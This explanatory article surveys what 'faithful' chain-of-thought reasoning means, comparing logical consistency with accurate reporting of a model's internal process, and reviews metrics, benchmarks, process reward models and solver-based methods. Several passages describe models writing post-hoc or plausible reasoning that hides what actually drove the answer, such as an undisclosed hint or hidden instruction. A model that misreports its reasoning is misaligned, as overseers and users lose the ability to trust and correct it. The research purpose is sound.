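# Faithfulness in Model-Generated Reasoning: Logical Consistency and Accurate Report of the Internal Process

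## The two meanings of faithful reasoning

On hard questions, most current large language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace, and one quality they look for in it is faithfulness, which has two meanings. Some researchers call reasoning faithful when its steps agree with the question and with each other. Others call it faithful when it accurately reports how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be faithful in one sense but not the other, so a claim that a model reasons faithfully means little unless the reader knows which sense was tested.

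### The parts of a chain of thought

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for grading reasoning, distinguishes the query, the trace and the final answer. The query is the question plus any documents the model receives with it. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls the juggler has. The trace is 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, then 8 / 2 = 4 blue ones, and the final answer is 4.

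Researchers first obtained such traces by prompting, either with worked examples or with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers of later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, trained them to write a trace without such a prompt. With ordinary prompting, the model writes the trace and answer as one continuous string, and *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing makes the answer depend on the steps before it. The model can still draw on the query. In the juggler illustration, a model also answers 4 without writing any steps, so the presence of correct steps does not show whether the model used them to reach its answer.

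Readers do not always see the trace itself. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace (such as a summary that the provider releases in its place), and the explanation on a user's screen. A summary can drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and it can look more coherent than the trace behind it, so evaluating the summary is not enough to evaluate the trace.

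### Two definitions, two standards

Lee and Hockenmaier record both definitions of faithfulness. They call the first, "logical consistency between the generated text and the query/previous steps" (the *consistency sense*), the most common, and cite Maynez and colleagues (2020), Creswell and Shanahan (2022) and Huang and colleagues (2024) for it. The second is "accurately representing the model's internal reasoning process" (the *process sense*). For this they cite Lyu and colleagues, who built a system in which a separate program computes the answer from the written steps, and Lanham and colleagues (2023), who altered written steps to see whether the answer changed. Their judgement that the consistency sense is most common comes from a survey about grading steps, where one would expect it to dominate. Work on explaining or overseeing models mostly uses the process sense.

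The two senses developed in separate literatures. In research on text generation, faithfulness has long meant agreement with a source. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a faithful summary as factually consistent with the input document, and a faithful translation as consistent with the original. In one of its examples of unfaithful output, the input is a table listing Frank Lino's birth date, his birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", and the generated sentence calls him a criminal defense attorney.

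Research on interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do, gave the word a different meaning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the term "faithful interpretability" to Harrington et al. (1985). They define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing and call for criteria that measure its degree.

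In both literatures, faithfulness is relative to a standard, and Lyu and colleagues distinguish the two standards in a footnote. In text generation, the standard is an explicit source, such as the document behind a summary, and the ground truth is "transparent". In interpretability, the standard is the model's underlying reasoning mechanism, and the ground truth is "usually unknown". Anyone who has the juggler question and the trace can check the trace's consistency by confirming that 16 is the number in the question and that half of 16 is 8. But the question and trace don't show whether the model got its 4 by halving 8. Li and colleagues accordingly describe faithfulness in the process sense as a relation between trace and computation, not a property of the trace alone.

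A toy problem from Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, makes this exact. They trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so that −1 counts as 96. A correct chain is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model could compute the 96 from the written middle step, or it could compute it directly from the original expression and ignore the middle step. The three researchers call these stepwise and skip-step reasoning. The text is identical and equally consistent in both cases. One can tell them apart by changing the written 18 to, say, 20. A stepwise model then gives 1, because 20 − 19 = 1, while a skip-step model still gives 96.

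Overwriting the 18 is an *intervention*, a deliberate change that a researcher makes to the prompt, the reasoning or the model's internals to see what else changes. It tests for *causal reliance*, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so that changing the reasoning can change the answer. *Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is settled internally.

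The process sense also includes *disclosure*, which is whether the reasoning mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Suppose a user adds "I think the answer is A" to a question, and this remark changes the model's answer from B to A. If the reasoning argues for A without mentioning the remark, it fails to disclose that influence, even if the argument is sound.

### Criteria that apply to the text

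Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for grading steps into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. The part of factuality that bears on faithfulness is *groundedness*: a step must state correctly what the query says. If a supplied document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the trace has 1789, the step is ungrounded. (The rest of factuality concerns knowledge from outside the query.)

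*Validity* concerns how a step relates to the steps before it. Some researchers require that the earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step not contradict them. In mathematics, the usual requirement is that a step contain no error of inference or calculation. For example, if a trace gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, then concludes that he died in 1965, the conclusion is an invalid step because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

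*Coherence* requires that everything a step relies on has already appeared in the text. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step produced 42. Coherence differs from validity, although several researchers treat it as a kind of validity. Deleting a middle step from a correct solution makes the next step incoherent but leaves it valid, since a reader can still deduce it from the query and the remaining steps. Annotators disagree about how much a writer may leave out, which is partly a matter of taste.

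A step's *utility* is whether it helps reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 4 + 5 = 9 is correct arithmetic but has no utility, because 9, 6 and 7 cannot make 24.

The consistency sense of faithfulness consists of groundedness and validity, which are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the information given says Einstein died in 1955 and the trace puts his death between 1960 and 1970, the error could be a misstated fact (groundedness) or a bad inference (validity). Lee and Hockenmaier leave the case open, and in the REVEAL benchmark human annotators made such decisions. Validity and utility are easier to tell apart, since an invalid trace can still reach the correct answer. The survey cites ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of errors in mathematical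 reasoning, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

All four criteria apply to the written reasoning and the answer it leads to, and none refers to the model's internals. However, Lee and Hockenmaier's coherence criterion does cover one failure of faithfulness in the process sense, a final answer that the earlier steps don't support.

Faithfulness in either sense is also different from correctness. A trace can follow logically from a document that is wrong. It can also accurately report a bad computation, and Lyu and colleagues say that their own system exposes the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones. A correct argument can also be unfaithful. Camburu, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, separates faithfulness from supplying "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand". If a model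 recalls an answer from its training data and then writes out a textbook proof of it, the proof is correct but is a false account of where the answer came from.

*Plausibility* is how convincing the reasoning looks to a human reader. Lyu and colleagues worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful in the process sense, because these encourage misplaced trust. In their example, a legal practitioner relies on a model that predicts reoffending, and the model's persuasive explanations hide its bias against racial minorities.

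Convincing reasoning need not be valid either, and automated readers are no harder to mislead than human ones. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a model reviewing computer code wrote that null characters in a piece of text would make one function underestimate the space two copying functions needed. A panel of three language models unanimously accepted the analysis, but a human audit and an independent expert both rejected it because all three functions stop at the same null character, so the overflow the model described could not arise that way.

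### Confusion between the senses

Wang, Yu and colleagues state that many researchers confuse the two senses. Their example is a survey of hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content. The survey defines "faithfulness hallucination" as output that diverges from the user's input or is inconsistent with itself. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the quality that such output lacks *input faithfulness*. They reserve *reasoning faithfulness* for whether the intermediate steps capture the model's internal decision-making.

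Their own survey does not fully separate the two meanings. Its methods for measuring reasoning faithfulness include a manual check by Xu and colleagues, which counts a case as faithful when the answer and the process are both correct and logical, and as unfaithful when the answer is right but the process is not. This check tests only the text, so a model that wrote a flawless derivation after settling on its answer would pass.

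An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD hosts but does not vet, conflates different senses of faithfulness. It defines faithfulness as the number of claims in an answer that the given context supports, divided by the total number of claims. The documentation of Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating language-model applications, gives the same formula. In its worked example, the context says that Einstein was a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context supports one of the two claims, so the score is 0.5. Defined this way, faithfulness is the same as groundedness. But the catalogue entry also recommends the metric for explainability, saying that it measures whether explanations reflect "the true factors behind model outputs". The formula cannot measure that, because it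 uses no information about the model.

Specialists sometimes classify the same paper under different meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier cite Lyu and colleagues for the process sense, whereas Wang, Alazali and Zhong list them under consistency checking and add that there is still no consensus on what constitutes faithful reasoning. Both classifications are understandable. Lyu and colleagues define faithfulness by the process, but their opening example of unfaithful reasoning is a mathematics problem whose final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the steps. A reader can spot that failure without knowing anything about the model's internals.

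The process sense has the further difficulty that researchers have to decide what to measure. The internal computation is not directly observable, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) puts it, so the usual evidence is behaviour. Some researchers edit the trace and watch the answer. Others plant a suggestion in the prompt and look for a mention of it in the trace, or remove a piece of knowledge from the model's parameters and ask the question again. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) compared several tests that leave the parameters alone and found that they often gave different verdicts on the same reasoning. They concluded that such tests are better understood as measures of *output self-consistency*, the agreement among a model's own outputs across related prompts. (A decoding method with a similar name, which takes a majority vote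 over many sampled answers, is something else.)

Later work has not removed the disagreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to score better on one test at a time and found that gains on one test that edits the reasoning did not consistently carry over to the others. Even a single test can give different results depending on the classifier used. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 traces from cases where a planted hint had changed the model's answer, and used three automatic classifiers to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The classifiers rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful.

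## Faithfulness as consistency with the question and earlier steps

The best argument for the consistency sense is that a reader can apply it from the text alone, without access to the model, and it settles what a user most needs to know before accepting an answer. Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks a model for the last day on which she can give notice. According to the trace, the lease ends on 31 August and requires 60 days' notice, so the last day is 2 July. If she finds both clauses in the lease and her own count gives the same date, she has good reason to send her letter by 2 July, even if the model did not reach the date by counting. Testing the model's internals would not give her any information about the lease.

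### From summaries to reasoning

The standard comes from research on summaries, where the source document corresponds to the lease. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist, and had four neural systems summarize the same articles. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, including the journalists', and marked any words that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

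The annotators sorted the unsupported words into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan, and one system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" that another system gave Goldsmith. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of summaries had at least one word that all three annotators marked as a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of the systems' summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%.

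By this measure the journalists did no better, since 76.9% of their summaries contained hallucinations. They had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and often included details that the article did not repeat. For example, the journalist's summary of the Goldsmith story dated the election to 2016, which is correct, but the article never gives the year. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries misused material from the article.

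A summary can therefore be unfaithful and true. Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happened by letting annotators consult Wikipedia and Google. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and a further 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so most of the additions were wrong. The researchers still favoured allowing true additions, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. The same question comes up with reasoning. If the trace about the lease adds that July has 31 days, a fact that isn't in the lease, that step would fail a strict test of groundedness even though no reader would object to it.

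Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, extended the standard from a source document to everything the user supplies, and to the output itself. They separate factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the real world or which nobody can verify, from faithfulness hallucination, which has three forms:

- *Instruction inconsistency*: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
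- *Context inconsistency*: a supplied passage says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary says that it rises in mountain ranges.
- *Logical inconsistency*: asked to solve 2x + 3 = 11, a model correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3.

The third form extended the word "faithfulness" to reasoning. In the equation example, the model's second step does not follow from its first, even though there is no source document to misquote. The first form is broader than the consistency sense as applied to reasoning, since a reply that answers a question instead of translating it may still be grounded and valid.

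Later work kept the class. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, uses nearly the same three headings. It counts unsupported information as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the context, which is a sensible way to treat additions that are true. It also counts omissions as errors when the task calls for a complete account of the source.

### A definition borrowed from logic

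Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, gave this view its most exact form. They adapted four definitions from textbook logic:

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is a set of statements and T is a sequence of steps.
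3. A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

In one of their training examples, the context includes the facts that the lion visits the cow and the cow visits the lion. Under one rule, the lion is nice if the cow visits it and something visits the cow. The selection is this rule and the two facts, and the inference is "the lion is nice". The step would not meet the third definition if its selection included "the cow is kind", which is not in the context. It would not meet the fourth if its inference were "the cow is nice". Connectedness therefore covers both groundedness and coherence.

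These four definitions describe texts, but Creswell and Shanahan say a system reasons faithfully when its "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". This is a claim about process, and they built a system to meet this definition. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the paper for the consistency sense, and the four definitions justify that citation.

The system divides each step between two separately trained language models. The selection model receives the question and the context and picks the statements to use. It can output only sentence labels, such as "sent 4", which a program replaces with the actual sentences. This prevents the model from adding a made-up premise. The inference model then receives the selected sentences and generates what follows from them. It is not given the question, so it cannot guess the answer and write it as a conclusion. The program adds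 the new inference to the context, and the cycle repeats.

A third model, the halter, determines when to stop. After each cycle, it predicts whether the question can be answered from the latest inference. If so, it receives a second prompt with only the inference and the answer options, and picks the option that matches best. If the system reaches its step limit first, it returns "Unknown". Creswell and Shanahan also trained a model to judge whether the latest step of a partial trace is correct, and used its scores to search among several candidate traces at once. They trained each component separately and did not optimize the whole system for correct answers.

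Every component was a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. On ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, the full system answered 88.1% of problems correctly, compared with 65.4% for a model trained to write a whole proof followed by an answer. Its accuracy fell to 63.4% on puzzles that needed five steps. On EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions with supporting facts, the system scored 78.1% overall. The table below compares its results on this dataset with those of three other systems. Task 1 provides only the facts needed to answer each question, and Task 2 adds distracting ones. "Proof Only" systems write the whole proof at once, and the halter then produces the answer. EntailmentWriter is an earlier proof-writing model that Creswell and Shanahan extended to give answers.

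| System | Correct, Task 1 | Correct, Task 2 | Problems with invented facts, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 7.8% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Proof Only, with halter and search | 82.9% | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection and inference, with halter and search | 83.2% | 72.9% | 0% |

On Task 2, the most accurate system invented facts in 40% of problems. Ranking the systems by their answers alone would have placed it above the one whose traces stayed within the context.

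The guarantee of validity holds only if each inference follows from its selection, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that no design based on language models can ensure this. Given a correct selection, the inference model was almost perfect on ProofWriter. On the science questions, which use looser language, only 64% of its inferences matched the reference according to an automatic similarity measure. The system also needs a context that contains the answer, which most users cannot supply.

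### Correct answers with invalid steps

Ordinary models write their traces freely, so someone has to check them afterwards, even when the final answer is correct. The best-known evidence for this is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collects 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error, if any, in each solution. One solution correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208° but then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The experts marked that step and stopped there, because later steps that follow correctly from a wrong value are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

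Among solutions with correct answers, the share that contained an error rose with difficulty. It was 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the figure Lee and Hockenmaier cite. These figures are dated, since they describe open models from 2024. They are also based on a broad definition of error, which includes missing justifications as well as false statements. For example, a solver who assumes without proof that a pattern continues has made an error even if the pattern does continue.

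*ProcessBench* also shows that the visible standard is harder to apply than the lease example suggests, because few people can reliably check a proof for an olympiad problem. The experts had reference solutions, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label, adding a fourth and fifth when the first three disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%.

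Newer figures depend heavily on the evaluator's criterion for flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 55.4% on GSM8K alone. The experts' figure for GSM8K was 3.5%, and their sample included solutions from models of the same size and families. The gap is probably mostly due to the criterion, since the 2026 paper uses a threshold on its own score. Neither figure is much evidence about frontier models.

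Models trained to reason at length raise a different problem, because they often make mistakes and then fix them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps of a trace serve as premises for later ones, and finds that in such models most wrong steps never feed into the final answer. In 40% of the unused cases the model had backtracked and tried another strategy, in 33.3% it had checked and corrected the step, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption behind it. However, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the older non-reasoning models and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss mostly did use their errors. Where most errors go unused, counting every trace that contains one overstates how often the argument for the answer is flawed. Judging a long trace therefore requires checking whether any error remains in that argument, as well as finding where the first error occurs.

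### How evaluators score steps

Researchers have three main kinds of automatic checker for reasoning steps. The oldest is an entailment model, which takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Maynez and colleagues found that its estimates correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than the alternatives did, at 0.431 against 0.197 for a standard measure of word overlap. They also noted that a summary can always pass by copying the first sentence of the article. A trace that only restates the question would pass a test of groundedness in the same way, so evaluators who care about good reasoning also measure utility.

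A process reward model is a language model with a small added component that gives each step a numerical score. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions and as rewards in training, and some reward search agents for steps grounded in what they retrieve. The scores depend heavily on the labels used to train the model. Human labels are expensive, so the developers of Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, labelled each step by how often continuations from it reached the correct answer. This measures the step's utility, which is a poor guide to validity on hard problems, where wrong steps often precede right answers. Results on *ProcessBench*, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, support this. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 out of 100, compared with 56.5 for a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels.

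Most process reward models judge each stage of a solution separately or treat everything after the first error as lost. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery. Their model estimates two probabilities for every step t: a break probability bₜ, that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability rₜ, that the step resolves an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors after step t, then

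gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ, with g₀ = 1.

As an invented example, suppose g is 0.95 after the first step. The second step looks like a mistake, with b = 0.8 and r = 0.1, so g drops to about 0.20. The third step corrects it, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, and g rises to about 0.91. A checker that stopped at the first error would have rejected the whole solution.

Because each value depends on the one before, Gan and colleagues can also train on solutions for which they know only whether the final answer was right. On average, their model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, by 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and by 2.1% when supplying rewards in training. These gains don't necessarily mean that the model judges individual steps more accurately. Training on final answers also brings back some of the risk that undermined Math-Shepherd, since a solution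 can reach the right answer despite an uncorrected error. Gan and colleagues try to limit this risk by using solutions that another model has already filtered.

The third kind of checker is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. Judges did best on *ProcessBench*, where OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024. They do less well on the long records that AI agents produce. *CatchBench* (2026) tested whether eleven judges could name the decisive mistake in failed agent runs. The top scorer, GPT-5.5, named it in 45% of runs, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, still missed about half. The task is harder than finding a wrong line of algebra, partly because the judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also suggests that the difficulty lies in locating errors. Between questions that draw on several documents and the more complex tasks of the GAIA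 benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy fell by 2.9% on individual steps and by 16.8% on finding the first error.

A judge's verdict can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

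Judges may also overrate text that resembles their own. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to correct for this when they measure "intra-chain faithfulness", meaning sound dependencies between steps and correct content within them. They cut a chain after some step and have a model write a second continuation with a deliberate fault, such as a skipped step or a wrong operation. The judge then picks the better continuation. Both come from a language model and share the same opening, so familiarity of style should not favour either. The score is the share of comparisons that the original continuation wins, over all the cuts and types of fault. They multiply this score by the judge's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer.

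In one example, the problem is to find a side of a right triangle. The chain that uses the sine correctly scores 0.998, and the one that treats the wrong side as the hypotenuse scores 0. In another example, a chain contains a sound argument that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, along with the irrelevant fact that any number raised to the power of 0 is 1. The extra fact does no harm to the argument, yet the chain scores only 0.596, so the method evidently penalizes digression as well as bad logic. Most of the evidence for the method is indirect, since it comes from the accuracy of the answers the method selects. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 78.7% with ordinary prompting to 86.6%, but on GSM8K the same version did slightly worse than ordinary prompting.

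After the original model has finished, the paper's interventions change the text that the judge reads. They show how firmly a judge prefers one text to another, but not whether the original model relied on any of its steps. Because the paper uses causal terms such as "intervention" and "causal effect", a reader could mistake the score for a measure of faithfulness in the process sense.

### Valid steps and an answer reached another way

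The obvious objection to the consistency sense of faithfulness is that a model can write perfectly logical reasoning but reach its answer by another route. Creswell and Shanahan's comparison systems show that an answer can depend only weakly on the proof written before it. When the researchers replaced the context in EntailmentBankQA with one from an unrelated problem, the model that writes a proof and then an answer still got 30.0% of questions right, against 64.6% with the proper context. Their own system, without search, fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. On ProofWriter, they removed the facts and left only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. The proof-and-answer model's accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points, so most of its correct answers did not come from deduction from the facts.

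The tenant can accept this objection and still send her letter, because a valid argument from true premises establishes its conclusion no matter where the conclusion came from, just as a proof can establish a theorem that a mathematician guessed years earlier. The objection doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether an answer is right and can check the steps.

The objection has more force when the steps do not settle the answer. Suppose the tenant asks instead whether she should renew the lease, and the trace recommends renewal because the rent is below the local average and the flat is near her work. Both statements may be grounded, and neither contradicts the other, so the trace passes the weaker test of validity that many evaluators use. But the same facts are compatible with advice to leave. If an instruction from the landlord's agency, which she cannot see, decided the recommendation,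 then the trace omits what she most needs to know, and checking it against the lease will not reveal the omission. The objection also matters to a developer who wants to predict the model's behaviour on later questions, because a sound proof of one answer is weak evidence about the others if the model did not use the proof to reach it.

One reply is to build systems in which the answer has to come from the steps. Creswell and Shanahan did this, and solver-based systems do it by passing the steps to a separate program. A valid trace is then more likely to reflect how the system reached its answer, but it can still leave out part of the process. Creswell and Shanahan's selection model receives the question and, in multiple-choice problems, the options too, so it could be biased towards one option from the start and select statements that lead to it. The inferences would still have to follow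 from statements in the context, which protects the user against a bad argument, but the trace would not explain the bias.

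## Faithfulness as a true account of how the answer was reached

When a lender in the United States refuses someone a loan, the law requires it to send her a notice with the principal reasons. Suppose the notice lists several recent applications for credit, so she waits a year and applies again. The lender refuses her again, because its model's decision was based on her debts, which haven't changed. She had made those applications, and they could have been a sensible ground for refusal, but she lost a year because they weren't the actual reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text and the purpose of the law require the stated reasons to be the real ones.

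The same need arises whenever someone uses an explanation as evidence about a model. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer fixing a model's error wants to know what caused it. If the explanation gives the wrong cause, the developer fixes the wrong thing. An absurd explanation does less harm, because few people will act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending.

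### What the tests assume

If faithfulness depends on the model's reasoning process, people cannot measure it by judging whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness this way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also tell evaluators not to measure faithfulness against correct answers, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Xu and colleagues' manual check for correct and logical reasoning conflicts with both points.

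Measuring how useful an explanation is does not show whether it is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlighting never shows what the model used.

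Evaluators therefore have to compare explanations with the model's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests in use in 2020 but endorsed none of them.

Under the *model assumption*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method of explanation then fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. It also fails if its explanation can itself make decisions, as a short list of rules can, and those decisions differ from the model's. The assumption is hard to believe because the stepwise and skip-step models in the modulo-97 example give the same answers to ordinary problems by different routes. Under this assumption, we would wrongly reject a method that explained them differently.

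Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. One test adds a constant to the input values and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Such tests are better at exposing bad explanation methods, because confirming that a method is good would take a very large number of inputs. They are also hard to apply to text, which has no equivalent of a tiny numerical change.

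Under the *linearity assumption*, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. If so, an explanation can consist of a list of the important words, and a researcher can test it by deleting words. Let s(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its decision given the full input x, and let R be the words that the explanation picks out. Two common measures are

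comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the words it marks as important should weaken the decision. It should also have a low sufficiency score, because those words alone should support the decision almost as well as the whole input.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a loan application mentions missed payments and heavy debt, and either is enough for the model to refuse. The probability of refusal is 0.90 with both and 0.88 with only one. An explanation that cites only the missed payments scores 0.02 on both measures. That is nearly perfect for sufficiency, where lower is better, but very poor for comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The factors' contributions are not independent, since each can substitute for the other. Comprehensiveness is the better guide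 for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because clearing the missed payments alone would not get her the loan.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the requirement to represent a model accurately leaves open which comparisons count, and they do not conclude that one of the measures is wrong. Evaluators have to justify their choice of comparisons by the setting in which people will use the explanation. The general definition has changed very little. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) used it to review more than 110 explanation methods, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses it and still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

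Jacovi and Goldberg themselves doubted that any explanation could be strictly faithful, and called such an explanation a "unicorn". An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will matter. A critic who searches long enough can therefore find a counterexample to any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg saw a clear trend of papers that did so. They wanted two kinds of graded measure instead. The first would apply to a model and a task, since a method might explain judgements of film reviews well enough but not answers to questions. The second would apply to a group of similar inputs or even to a single decision. They left the exact criteria to later work. The loan applicant needs the second kind, because she cannot learn from an average over all the lender's notices whether hers is false.

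### Computing the answer from the written steps

In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the answer had to come from the written steps, but a language model still produced it. Lyu and colleagues went further with Faithful CoT, which removes the language model from the last stage. In the first stage, translation, the model turns the question into a chain that mixes English comments with code. In the second, problem solving, the answer comes from running the code with a deterministic solver, a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

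In the simplest example, a parking lot has 3 cars, 2 more arrive, and the question is how many cars it has now. The prompt includes eight worked examples in the required format. The model splits the question into subquestions, notes which of them depend on others, cites the words that support each answer and writes a line of Python for each. The chain looks roughly like this (the variable names are illustrative):

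```
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning?
#    (independent, support: "there are 3 cars")
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
#    (independent, support: "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the parking lot?
#    (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

A Python interpreter skips the comments, which begin with #, runs the three lines of code and returns 5. The model never writes that number itself. If someone changed the 2 in the code to a 4, the interpreter would return 7. The answer depends causally on the code by design, so nobody has to run an experiment to confirm this.

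Other tasks use other solvers. In a puzzle from CLUTRR, a dataset about family relationships, Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent. The model writes these two relationships in a fixed notation. A small inference engine then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. The last column of the table shows Codex's accuracy when it wrote the same kind of chain but predicted the answer itself.

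| Dataset | Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Faithful CoT | Without the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| SayCan | Planning for a kitchen robot | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA | True-or-false general knowledge | 72.5% | 63.0% | – |

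The method did worse than ordinary prompting on StrategyQA. Lyu and colleagues examined questions that only ordinary prompting got right and found that 29% of the method's errors were syntax errors in Datalog, a logic language that they think was rare in Codex's training data. Many of these questions are also hard because of the facts they require rather than the reasoning, so a solver helps less.

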